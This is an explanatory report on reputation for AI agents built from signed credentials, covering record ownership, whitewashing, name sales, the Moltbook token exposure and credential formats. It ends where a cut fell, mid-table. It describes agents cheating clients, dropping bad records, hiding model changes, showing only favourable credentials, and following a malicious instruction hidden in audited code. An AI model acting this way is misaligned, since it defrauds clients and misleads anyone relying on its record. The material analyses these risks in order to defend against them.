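# Reputation for AI agents built from many issuers' credentials: verification, aggregation and manipulation

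## What a reputation made of credentials is

A reputation system gathers evidence about how a party has behaved in past dealings and gives it to those considering dealing with that party. A shopping site, for example, collects star ratings, averages them and shows the result, and buyers have to trust the site at every step. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan, use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, have begun to trade with one another across company boundaries, often without a single site as intermediary. Researchers have therefore proposed building an agent's reputation from verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements by an issuer about a subject that anyone can check for tampering. A marketplace could sign one for a completed sale, or a former client for a finished job. Together, the credentials form the agent's track record,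 which a reader can use to compute a score or examine entry by entry.

Suppose a small company runs an online shop and has just rewritten its card payment code. Before the code goes live, the company's purchasing agent has to hire another agent to audit it for security flaws. One candidate offers to do the job overnight at a good price, but neither the company nor its agent has dealt with it before. A careless auditor may miss a flaw that thieves later use to steal card numbers, and a dishonest one may find the flaw, keep quiet and sell it. The buyer would have trouble noticing either, since a report of "no flaws found" reads the same whether the code is sound or the auditor barely looked.

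### Who, what and how

The buyer's agent needs to know who the candidate is, what it is allowed to do, and how it has behaved. These are easy to confuse because software tends to record all three in similar-looking signed files.

The web already has tools for establishing identity. When a browser connects to a secure site, it checks a certificate for the site's domain name. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a certificate proves that somebody owns the domain but carries no information about the code or behaviour of an agent that runs there. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the newer identifiers described below, which establish identity but not behavioural reputation.

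In the audit case, the candidate needs permission from both its operator and the buyer. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, must have authorised it to take on contracts. The buyer must decide what to open up, probably the source code and certainly not the live payment keys. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it suggests access that lasts only as long as the task and may need a human's approval. A good reputation score can be one reason to grant a standing permission, but an agent with every permission it needs can still do harm. In the "confused deputy" problem, which the paper cites, an attacker tricks an agent with valid credentials into misusing them.

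Reputation concerns how an agent behaves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero define it as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for the job at hand. An agent with an excellent record in legal translation may therefore fall well short of what the shop wants for its payment code. Existing identity tools do little to help a client judge behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of Indicio, a company that already issues credentials that let an agent prove its capabilities, authorisations and provenance. According to the survey, none of the tools it covers can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or whether someone has manipulated it.

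### Signatures, credentials and identifiers

A digital signature rests on a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message m, the owner computes

σ = Sign(private key, m),

and anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, σ). The check succeeds if the matching private key produced σ from exactly that message. If somebody changes a single character of m, it fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a new σ that passes. The reader learns which key signed the message and that the message has not changed since.

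A verifiable credential applies this to statements about a subject. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines the current format, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web, adopted in May 2025. Each credential contains one or more claims by the same issuer, and each claim has a subject, a property and a value, as in "Pat; alumnus of; Example University". A past client of the candidate might write "this agent; audited; our checkout module". The credential also includes details such as the issuer's identifier, the dates between which the credential is valid and a way to check whether the issuer has revoked it. The issuer's signature covers the whole credential.

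Claims need stable names for the parties, and decentralised identifiers (DIDs) can supply them. A DID is a string such as did:example:123456789abcdefghi that leads to a public file, the DID document, which typically lists one or more public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever holds a matching private key can prove control of the DID by signing something with it, without a central authority's permission. A party can also create as many DIDs as it wants. The specification presents this as a way to keep one's different dealings separate, but it also lets an agent with a bad record start again under a new DID.

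Put together, these parts allow an exchange between three roles:

1. The candidate finishes an audit for an earlier client. The client, as issuer, signs a credential whose subject is the candidate's DID and sends it to the candidate.
2. The candidate, as holder, stores the credential with the others it has collected.
3. The shop's purchasing agent, as relying party, asks for evidence of work on payment code. The candidate chooses credentials that bear on the request, bundles them and signs the bundle with its own private key. The W3C's name for the bundle is a presentation.
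4. The purchasing agent looks up the issuers' public keys, checks every signature, and makes sure that no credential has expired and that no issuer has revoked one. It also checks the candidate's signature on the bundle, because otherwise an impostor could copy another agent's credentials and pass them off as its own.
5. The purchasing agent decides which of the issuers to believe, and about what.

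The purchasing agent does not have to contact the earlier clients, except to look up keys and revocation notices they have published. A reference therefore remains usable when the client who wrote it is busy or does not reply. The W3C specification gives exact rules for the checks in step 4 but leaves step 5 to the relying party, which it calls the verifier. Raskar and colleagues sketch a possible policy for step 5. A client could accept credentials only from a list of approved issuers, or require at least two independent audits.

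### Carrying a record or posting it

In the exchange just described, the agent keeps its own record. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) treats this as the ideal arrangement: credentials sit in the subject's own storage, and others see them only on demand. The agent can then take its record from one marketplace to the next, and no marketplace can withhold it. The arrangement also protects third parties. A firm may be glad to sign a reference for an agent that found eleven flaws in its payment system, but much less glad to see that reference made public.

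The idea is older than the W3C formats. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt described what they called certified reputation. Each agent asked its partners for a rating after every transaction, stored the ratings, and showed them to prospective partners, somewhat like job references. The main advantage was availability, since an agent had ratings to show after only a few jobs, and a newcomer who knew nobody could still read them. In *Certified Reputation* (2006), the same researchers found that it helped agents pick better partners more quickly than trust models without it. They also noted that a rational agent will present only its best ratings, so the reader should assume that the record overstates how well the agent performs.

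The alternative is a registry, a shared public list of agents where others post feedback about them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) specifies one for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to Xiong and colleagues, a client who revokes feedback there flags the entry but does not delete it. An agent cannot remove an unwelcome entry from such a list, and every reader sees the same entries. But the shop would be reading whatever anyone with write access posts, and clients who value confidentiality may post nothing.

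Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero compare similar options and observe that an agent can inflate its standing even on a tamper-proof ledger of completed tasks by accepting only simple, low-risk work. They propose replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a particular context. The shop could then see that forty glowing entries all concerned trivial websites. But the candidate would choose which entries to show, a disadvantage for the shop compared with the ledger.

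The two arrangements can also be combined. Raskar and colleagues propose a public index with records of at most 120 bytes, each pointing to a longer signed document about the agent, hosted on the agent's own domain or by a third party. The index stays small and makes the agent easy to find, and the signed document can change as often as necessary. Having a public pointer to the document does not require the agent to include its failures there.

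### The claim that such a reputation is auditable and expressive

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2025), a paper about markets in which AI agents trade with one another, gives the fullest account of what credentials might do for reputation. It describes a "trust triangle" in which a marketplace signs a credential for a seller agent, the seller stores it as proof of its track record, and a later buyer checks it, "trusting it only if they trust the issuer". The seller's reputation is then a portfolio of credentials, which might show "successful transaction completion", certified proficiency in a skill, or access to a stated amount of computing power. The paper claims that a reputation built from diverse issuers' credentials would be "formally auditable" and also specific and expressive enough to fit particular uses.

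With many issuers, no single company controls the record, and the shop can give a testing laboratory more weight than an anonymous client. But the proposal takes up about a paragraph, and the authors do not build a prototype, try any attacks or say how to combine the credentials into a judgement. They call a purely theoretical approach insufficient and recommend pilot programmes in regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies and regulators could try out small agent economies. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three of the same authors published five months later, develops the design further but is also a proposal.

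The two adjectives need more precise definitions before anyone can test whether they apply. A record is expressive if a reader can use it to answer a question specific to a job. The shop cannot tell from an average of 4.8 stars whether the candidate finds flaws in payment code. It could judge this much better from a credential that lists the type of code, the size of the job, the flaws found and the flaws that surfaced afterwards. The W3C format permits such detail because issuers can define their own properties, but it doesn't guarantee that issuers will record the detail or that strangers will understand their terms.

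"Auditable" covers at least four properties, and a reputation can have some of them without the others. Suppose the candidate shows the shop a set P of nine credentials. Seven come from former clients, one from a testing laboratory, and one from a marketplace that rates the candidate 4.8 out of 5. All nine signatures pass verification, and the purchasing agent applies some rule f to the set to get a score s = f(P).

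A record is authentic if the stated issuers signed it and nobody has altered it since. Signatures establish this reliably, provided that the issuers have kept their private keys safe and the purchasing agent has the right public key for each issuer. Authenticity is the only one of the four properties that a signature secures by itself.

Completeness means that nothing relevant has been left out, especially anything unfavourable. The candidate may have had ten clients, three of whom signed credentials reporting flaws that it had missed. If it withholds those three, the signatures on the remaining nine documents are still valid, because each signature covers only its own document. An angry client may also have written nothing at all. The shop therefore can't tell from the signatures alone whether P has a gap.

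A score is reproducible if anyone with the record and the rule can recompute it. The shop can recompute its own s but not the marketplace's 4.8, because it lacks the underlying ratings and the formula. The signature on the 4.8 proves only that the marketplace stated that number, so the shop must again take a website's word for it. This leaves open which scores outsiders can recompute when clients want their ratings kept private, and whether a recomputed score means anything when the issuers behind it used different scales.

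Groundedness means that each entry records a real interaction and states its outcome correctly. One of the seven clients may belong to the candidate's own operator and have signed for an audit that never took place. Another may have honestly praised an audit as thorough in the week it was delivered, months before a missed flaw came to light. Both credentials would pass every check in the W3C specification, in which Sporny and colleagues write, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The shop would need further evidence that the audit happened and that its result was right, and it is an open question who could supply it for work as hard to judge as a search for hidden flaws.

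## Deciding whose record it is

All nine credentials that the candidate auditor shows list the same DID as their subject. That DID represents a combination of a language model, instructions, tools, memory and a company, each of which can change while the DID stays the same. The shop has to decide which of these the credentials describe before it can use the credentials to predict how the next audit will go.

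### What a record can belong to

A record could belong to a key, to a numbered entry in a registry, to the operator, or to a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools and memory. The choice matters mainly when the operator installs a new model, someone copies the agent, a thief gets the key, or the owner sells the identity.

| The record belongs to | New model | Copying | Key theft | Sale |
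|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key | Carries over unnoticed | All copies with the key share it | The thief has it, and the owner starts again | The buyer gets it, and outsiders cannot tell |
| A registration | Carries over, unless the entry includes a version | Copies behind one entry share it | The thief can use the entry or transfer it | The buyer gets it, perhaps with a visible transfer |
| An operator | Carries over | All copies add to one record | The operator disowns the old key and names a new one | Stays with the seller, unless the buyer takes the whole company |
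| A configuration | Ends, and a new record starts | Copies share it until their memories diverge | Useless to a thief, if readers can check what is running | Goes to a buyer who changes nothing |

Keys are the easiest of these to check, but they offer no protection once stolen. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in January 2026, gave each agent a secret token for logging in. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes finding 1.5 million of these tokens in a database that anyone on the internet could read. An attacker could have used them to post as the agents they belonged to, including those with the most "karma", the site's reputation points. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's warning.

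A registration gives an agent a stable public number but may reveal nothing about what software is running. In the public discussion of ERC-8004, the blockchain registry standard that De Rossi and colleagues proposed, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover the language model behind it, although agents with different models can behave very differently. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft specification that partly meets the objection. Each agent's name combines a version number with the operator's internet domain, so a new version gets a new name. However, the operator chooses the version number and could change the model without updating that number.

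Proposals for agent identity differ on how much must stay the same for an agent to count as the same agent. Sharif's *Agent Identity Framework* (2026) gives each running instance a separate, non-transferable identity, so two copies running at the same time are two agents. This helps an investigator find out which copy leaked a file, but an instance may exist for only one job and so have almost no record of its own. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, defining the agent by its lasting identity, memory and executable code, so it remains the same agent even if the operator replaces the model, the server and the surrounding software. That suits a user who wants a personal assistant to remember an unfinished task. The shop, however, needs an auditor that can find the flaw, and one that remembers every past client may still miss it if its model has been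 replaced with a weaker one.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity bind the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. This is more useful to the shop than any single choice from the table, because a reader who can see all these parts can tell which of them changed and decide how much of the record still applies.

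### Four hundred jobs under an old model

Suppose the candidate has completed 400 audits with one model, and 388 of them, or 97%, turned out well. Its operator then replaces the model. The new version is worse, and only three in four of its audits turn out well. A client who wants one success rate can give each old job a weight w between 0 and 1 and compute

score = (388w + s) / (400w + n),

where n is the number of jobs under the new model and s is the number that went well. Keeping the old record means w = 1, and discarding it means w = 0. The middle row below uses w = 0.1, an arbitrary discount.

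| Treatment of the old record | Day of the change | After 20 new jobs, 15 good | After 100 new jobs, 75 good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (w = 1) | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Discount (w = 0.1) | 97% | 90% | 81% |
| Discard (w = 0) | No score | 75% | 75% |

Keeping the old record hides the decline, because the score would take almost 190 new jobs to fall below 90% even though the failure rate has risen from 3% to 25%. Discarding it shows the decline at once, although 20 jobs are too few for a precise estimate. But the agent then has no score on the day of the change, even if the new model is better, so operators have a reason to postpone or conceal upgrades.

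Some evidence weighs against keeping an agent's record whole when its model changes. *The Moving Target* (2026) audits how trust-benchmark scores drift between releases of open-source chat models, and concludes that a score should not be assumed to carry over to a later generation without being measured again. The study covers benchmarks rather than paid jobs, but an auditing agent depends on its model for much the same abilities. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a strict rule that a change of version cancels earlier evidence and requires a new check.

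A better rule would use different weights for different claims. The candidate's skill at finding flaws depends heavily on the model, so w should be close to zero for that claim until the new version has passed a test. Whether it kept source code confidential, delivered on time and admitted its mistakes depends more on the company and its procedures, so the old jobs remain good evidence for those claims. A client could estimate suitable weights from how other agents' results changed after their models were replaced.

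None of this works if the client does not learn of the change. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed system that materially affects how it behaves for users. The definition includes changes that do not alter the model's weights, such as a new safety filter or a new rule for routing requests between models. An operator that rents a model from another company may not know about such a change either.

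Letting new versions start with a clean record is also risky. A version change that cancels an agent's 388 successes also cancels its 12 failures, and an agent with 150 failures has even more to gain from announcing version 2. Clients can limit this abuse by keeping failures visible on the operator's record, though an operator can escape that record too if it can easily take on a new identity.

### Whitewashing and the dues that newcomers pay

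Whitewashing is dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies its effects with a repeated game. In each period, M players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name without penalty and then looks exactly like a real newcomer.

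When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish a cheat in the next period. If players can change names freely and newcomers are treated well, a player can cheat, collect 2 points instead of 1, and return as a newcomer. Players could deter this by all cheating after a single offence by anyone. But people make mistakes and some are malicious, so in a large population an offence occurs in almost every period and cooperation collapses.

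Friedman and Resnick found a more robust equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and called it "paying your dues". Veterans with good records cooperate with one another, as do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats with some probability q. A player who drops a name therefore risks being cheated as a newcomer again.

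The required q follows from a short calculation, here for a large population with very few mistakes. Cheating another veteran brings 1 extra point now. The cheat is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α, and as a newcomer then expects (2 − α)q fewer points than a veteran in good standing. Cheating stops paying when

(1 − α)(2 − α)q = 1.

If players stay ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and q is about 0.58, so veterans must exploit newcomers in more than half of their meetings. Each such meeting produces 1 point in total instead of 2. Averaged over all players, the loss is α(1 − α)q, which equals α/(2 − α), and the average payoff per period is

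1 − α/(2 − α).

With α = 0.1, this comes to about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. The average loss is small, but it falls mostly on newcomers, who have done nothing wrong.

The authors then proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and mistakes are rare but do happen. Any equilibrium has to make a veteran's position worth enough more than a newcomer's, or veterans will cheat and return as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to have newcomers give something up to veterans, because veterans receive part of what newcomers lose. Having newcomers start with tiny jobs among themselves wastes more. Groups can spare newcomers this loss after a period without any offence, but in a large population such periods almost never occur.

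Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices and card traders without a reputation who have to send their card first. A new auditing agent might have to offer a discount or start with code that matters little. The result is why the shop should not give an unknown agent the benefit of the doubt, even though this is unfair to an honest one.

The game has equal stakes in every meeting, whereas a good reputation usually brings an agent more valuable work, and so more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model with this feature. An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of business. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the business once and restarts from a weaker position. If reputations change very slowly and the agent has put up no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever

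θ > f/(1 − β),

where β is how much the agent values next period's income relative to this period's. With a fee of 6% and a possible theft of 70%, which the authors use as their baseline, the future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of business to an agent with β = 0.9, and cheating pays better as the reputation grows. For a more patient agent with β = 0.95 they are worth 1.2, and the reputation is a restraint.

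The paper also compares two penalties for getting caught. In one, the agent's rating falls but the length of its record survives. In the other, both drop almost to zero. The second penalty generally leaves fewer situations in which an agent gains by cheating. A registry that lets an agent caught cheating keep credit for its long history therefore deters cheating less, at least in the model. The paper reports no test of the model on data from real agents.

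### Entry fees and one name per person

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid mistreating honest newcomers. One is to charge a fee for each new name. This discourages whitewashing, but the fee has to be large enough to deter everyone, and people differ in wealth. Suppose players stay for ten periods and the rich feel the loss of money only a hundredth as strongly as the poor. A poor player can gain at most 10 points in that time and will not pay more than that to join. To a rich player, a fee of 10 feels like a tenth of a point, far less than the one point gained by cheating once. For agents that audit payment code, the fee would have to be comparable to the value of stolen card data, and few honest beginners could pay it.

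The other remedy is to let each person have only one name in each community, which the authors call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. People can still use ordinary names, but others distrust them, so everyone who means to behave well uses the special one. Cooperation then returns to the level it has under permanent names. The community need not learn who anybody is, because an intermediary can issue the names with a blind signature:

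1. A person creates a new key pair for the community and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. She signs the request with the key of her real identity and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has not asked before, and signs the disguised key without seeing what it is.
4. She removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid on the real public key, and she can show it to others as a certificate.

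The intermediary knows that she has a name but not which one, unless it guesses from the timing. The method only works if everyone already has a key tied to a unique real identity, so someone must first have found a way to tell people apart.

### Buying a good name

A party without a good record can also buy one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past performance. If customers cannot see when a name changes owner, a market for names always exists, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would pay more to any firm with a good name, so bad firms would want one too. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. Good names still give customers some information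 in these models, though less than they would like.

A firm that is about to close may have more reason to keep treating customers well if it can sell its name. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which private sales of names preserve good behaviour in this way. But Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

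Some AI agent registries support such sales by design. Under ERC-8004, a draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent's registration is a transferable blockchain token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. Clients post their feedback under the agent's number, so a buyer acquires the ratings too. Xiong and colleagues note that the registry clears the agent's payment address at each transfer, which stops payments from going to the seller but leaves the ratings in place.

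Unlike the transfers Tadelis assumed, these are visible to anyone on the blockchain. A careful client could count only feedback from after the last transfer, but it should not treat every transfer as a sale. Xiong and colleagues found one account, associated with the platform Nookplot, that had received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses, apparently as a registration service. An owner can also sell an agent without transferring the token, by handing over the private key or the company that holds it.

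*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to extend ERC-8004, would make the tokens non-transferable so that nobody can sell an earned reputation. This would prevent open sales of the tokens, but an owner could still privately sell whatever controls the token. It would also hinder legitimate transfers, such as when one company takes over another's auditing business along with its staff and methods.

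### Tying agents to operators or people

If the record belongs to a verified operator, an agent can't escape its record by taking a new key, and copies of it can't pass as independent agents. The operator would need a new legal identity to start again, which is harder to get than a new DID, though a determined fraudster can register another company. But an operator's record is less specific than an agent's, because an operator with an excellent translation agent may run a poor auditing agent. The shop would do best to ask for a record of this operator's auditing agents, broken down by model version.

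Registry data alone will not show who operates an agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents on Ethereum, most of them idle, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain, a similar network. Some large owners are platforms that register identities for others but do not operate the agents. A client who assumed that each wallet's owner operated its agents would therefore blame the wrong party for some agents' failures.

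Moltbook gives an idea of how far agents can outnumber people. A widely repeated estimate puts about 17,000 humans behind 1.5 million agents. The figures come from Wiz, which examined Moltbook's exposed database around 31 January and compared the number of registered agents with the number of owner accounts, finding an average of 88 agents per owner. Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's findings on 2 February, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeats the figures and credits Wiz.

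These are counts of accounts, not verified people, and one person may have had several. The average doesn't show whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had hundreds of thousands. Wiz found no limit on how fast agents could be registered and no check that an "agent" was an AI. The 17,000 is a rough figure for one site in one week, but it is enough to show that a client can't treat 88 favourable agents as 88 independent opinions.

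Proof of personhood checks that each credential holder is a different human being, and it can do this without revealing who they are. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, argues that such credentials can support accountability in online discussion without public naming, provided that standing lasts and sanctions are credible. A reputation system for agents could use them to give each person one lasting record, however many agents that person runs. The credentials would not show whether those agents can, for example, audit code, and a person with no use for a credential could rent it to someone else. For commercial services, a verified company is usually the more relevant party, since it signs the contract and can pay damages.

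### What linking an agent to a person reveals

Linking more of an agent's acts to one party makes the agent's record more useful, but it also reveals more about the person the agent serves. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses this conflict. Flanagan writes that one strong reason to identify agents is to settle who is liable when something goes wrong. But an agent's requests can reveal much more than a browsing history. A person might ask for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a job interview they are hiding from their current employer. If several services can link different requests to the same person, together they can reconstruct all of this.

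At the meeting, working groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. Flanagan adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. No settled standard exists yet. Sharif's framework is an individual draft without formal standing at the IETF. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

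Friedman and Resnick's scheme, which gives each person a separate name in each community, is a compromise. A person's agents could build a lasting record in a travel market and another in a medical forum, and nobody could connect the two. But a good record in one market would count for nothing in the next, so the scheme gives up portability, one of the main attractions of credentials that an agent carries itself. Blind signatures also make it hard to find the person after a serious fraud, since even the intermediary does not know who uses which name. An intermediary that kept that information could answer a court order, but it could also leak or misuse it.

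How much privacy a person should give up depends on which side of the deal they are on. A traveller who sends an agent to book a flight can usually pay in advance, so the airline has little need for a history. The auditor wants access to a shop's payment code and could do lasting damage with it, so the shop can reasonably insist on dealing with a named company, without asking for the names of that company's other clients.

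## Writing credentials specific enough to be useful

Once the shop knows which company and which model a credential describes, it still has to learn whether the candidate is good at finding flaws in payment code. The marketplace's 4.8 out of 5 is little help. Raskar and colleagues have the same number in a sample document for a translation agent, in a field named "performanceScore". The sample names an auditor and the date of the last audit, but gives no scale, task or method, so a reader has nothing to compare the 4.8 with. The field beside it is much clearer. It gives the agent's availability over 90 days as 99.93%, which a reader can compare with another agent's.

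Some proposed credentials do not cover performance. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for connecting agents, includes signed credentials for an agent's skills (packages of code it can run) and for the outside tools it may call. The shop could learn from these that the candidate has a code scanner, but not whether it uses the scanner well.

### A credential for one security audit

Suppose the testing laboratory among the candidate's issuers planted 40 flaws in a copy of an online checkout and asked the candidate to find them. Its credential could look like this:

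| Field | The laboratory's entry | What the 4.8 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Security audit of source code that handles card payments | Whether the jobs were audits at all |
| Difficulty | 22,000 lines of code with 40 planted flaws, 10 of them hard to find | Whether the jobs were trivial |
| Property tested | Finding flaws that expose card data or let a buyer change a price | Whether clients rated skill, speed or good manners |
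| Method | One eight-hour run, after which two engineers compared the agent's report with the list of flaws | Whether anyone checked the work |
| Outcome | 31 of 40 flaws found (higher is better), 6 false alarms (lower is better) | How many jobs went badly, and how badly |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | Whether the ratings are a week or a year old |
| Configuration | Model name and version, with fingerprints of the instructions and tools | Which model did the work |
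| Expiry | 3 March 2027, or earlier if the configuration changes | When to stop relying on it |

A credential should state how a score was measured, because the method can change the result a great deal. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one report and 48.8 in another on the same knowledge test, MMLU, when evaluators ran it with different software. The credential should also state whether higher or lower scores are better. The paper points out that 0.31 is a good result on a measure of toxic output but a poor one on a test of writing code.

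Difficulty is the field that issuers are most likely to skip. Suppose the candidate found 27 of the 30 easy flaws but only 4 of the 10 hard ones. The total of 31 would then hide the result that matters most to the shop, since its own programmers can find the easy flaws. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, model this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts ability and difficulty on one scale. They split an agent's ability into a part m for the language model and a part s for the scaffold, which is the software around the model, such as its tools and standing instructions. For a task of difficulty d,

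P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + s − d))).

An agent with m + s = 1 succeeds on 88% of tasks with d = −1, 50% of those with d = 1, and 12% of those with d = 3. A success rate is therefore very weak evidence of ability unless the difficulty of the tasks is also known.

An issuer may not know how difficult a job was, but it can describe the job. Across four coding benchmarks, Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and the correct solution. Their predictions of which agents would succeed beat a baseline that assumed each agent would perform at its average. The method doesn't work for a brand-new model, but it can make predictions for a model and a scaffold that nobody has tested together, provided that each has results in other combinations. This is a good reason to record the model separately from the rest of the configuration.

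*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a certificate that could serve as a pattern for the configuration and expiry fields. It binds an agent's public key to the model's provider, name and version, to start and end dates, and to a hash of the agent's list of skills. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The agent loses access if its current skills no longer match the certified hash, but not if only its memories or preferences change. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider could alter such a tool internally without changing the hash.

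Expiry dates suit claims about present ability better than records of past events. If an agent leaked a client's code in May, that will still be true the following May, and an expiry date would only help the agent escape its record.

A former client could fill in most of the same fields, but not the "of 40". Clients know how many flaws an agent reported and perhaps how many surfaced later, but not how many remain. An honest client would write "9 confirmed flaws, 1 more discovered within 90 days" and leave out any percentage. Clients may also hesitate to give so much detail, because the date, programming language and value of the payments could together identify them. Giving the value as a range, such as $1 million to $10 million a year, would reduce that risk with little loss of useful detail.

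### Evidence events and reputation cards

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a common format for such entries. Each time somebody checks a job, the system records an "evidence event":

e = (agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp, integrity).

The regime specifies which properties the check covered, by what method, and what counted as passing. Strength ranks the regimes by how informative they are and how hard they are to fool. Static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, ranks below automated tests, which rank below review by an expert who tries to break the work. The integrity field records later events, such as a dispute, a reversal or a financial penalty. With events in this form, a reader can count how many tasks of a given type succeeded under a given regime at a given strength.

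The format covers most of the laboratory's table, but it has no separate field for the agent's configuration or for expiry. Strength is also only a ranking, so the shop can see that an expert review is worth more than a scan, but not how much more.

The framework then groups the events into a separate reputation card for each kind of work. Each card shows the success rate, the quality of the checks and how recent they are. In the paper's example, two agents compete to audit a financial contract that handles $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, and 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts reviewed the audits by hand. A single overall score would probably rank α higher, but β looks better on the security cards because it has three times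 as many audits and much stronger evidence for them.

This design has not been tested in an experiment. The authors invented α and β, and nobody has yet shown that clients who choose by card get better audits than clients who choose by overall score. The authors also say that no standard vocabulary exists for describing verification regimes to a machine. Until one does, "expert review" could mean a month's work by one issuer and an afternoon's by another, and the two would look the same on the cards.

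### A benchmark score as a credential

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a working system, and their paper *AgentDID* includes a sample credential for an agent's abilities. The agent scored 0.785 out of 1.000 on version 0.2.1 of AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents. The credential breaks this down into 0.82 for planning, 0.75 for using tools in a simulated shop, 0.68 for working with an operating system and 0.89 for lateral thinking. It also links to the full report and includes a hash of the test data. This is far better than a bare 4.8, since a reader can look up the test and confirm that 0.785 is the plain average of the four parts.

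The sample shows no test date, expiry date or model version. It also omits the number of tasks and a margin of error, so a reader can't tell whether 0.785 is meaningfully better than a rival's 0.76. The paper says that verifiers check each credential's validity period, and that other credentials describe the agent's underlying model. But nothing in the sample links the score to the model that was tested, so a reader can't tell whether the score still holds after an update.

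AgentDID also runs a live check just before two agents work together. The verifier asks the other agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is online and that its tools respond, but a much weaker model could also pass, so the check does not show that the agent would still score 0.785.

In the experiments, registering a DID cost about $0.88 at typical Ethereum prices, a full check took about 13.5 seconds even with 50 pairs of agents at once, and the average credential took up 1.23 kilobytes. Adding a date and a model version would barely increase that size. The experiments did not test whether agents with higher scores do better work. For the shop, the closest of the four sub-scores is the one for operating systems, which has little to do with finding a flaw in a checkout.

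### Free choice, fixed fields and thin categories

If issuers can write whatever they like, they can describe any job, but readers will struggle to compare the credentials. An early draft of the blockchain registry standard ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, required a score from 0 to 100 but let developers choose the tags, short labels for what the score measures. Such a score couldn't naturally express a response time of 560 milliseconds or a trading loss of 3.2%. The deployed version accepts almost any number, including negative ones, and still lets developers choose the tags. Xiong and colleagues then found ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100 under the same tag.

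A fixed format works best for a narrow task with a clear outcome. *Foresight Arena* (2026) proposes one for agents that forecast events. It records the forecasts on a blockchain, and a buyer can rerun the scoring rule over the agent's whole history. But a format written last year for code audits might have a field for flaws found and none for whether the agent resisted a malicious instruction hidden in the code. An issuer who saw the agent follow such an instruction would have nowhere to record it.

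More detailed credentials also leave fewer entries in each category. Suppose an agent has done 500 jobs, and 90% of the jobs in each category went well. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate.

| Number of categories | Jobs in each | Successes in each | Likely range of the true rate |
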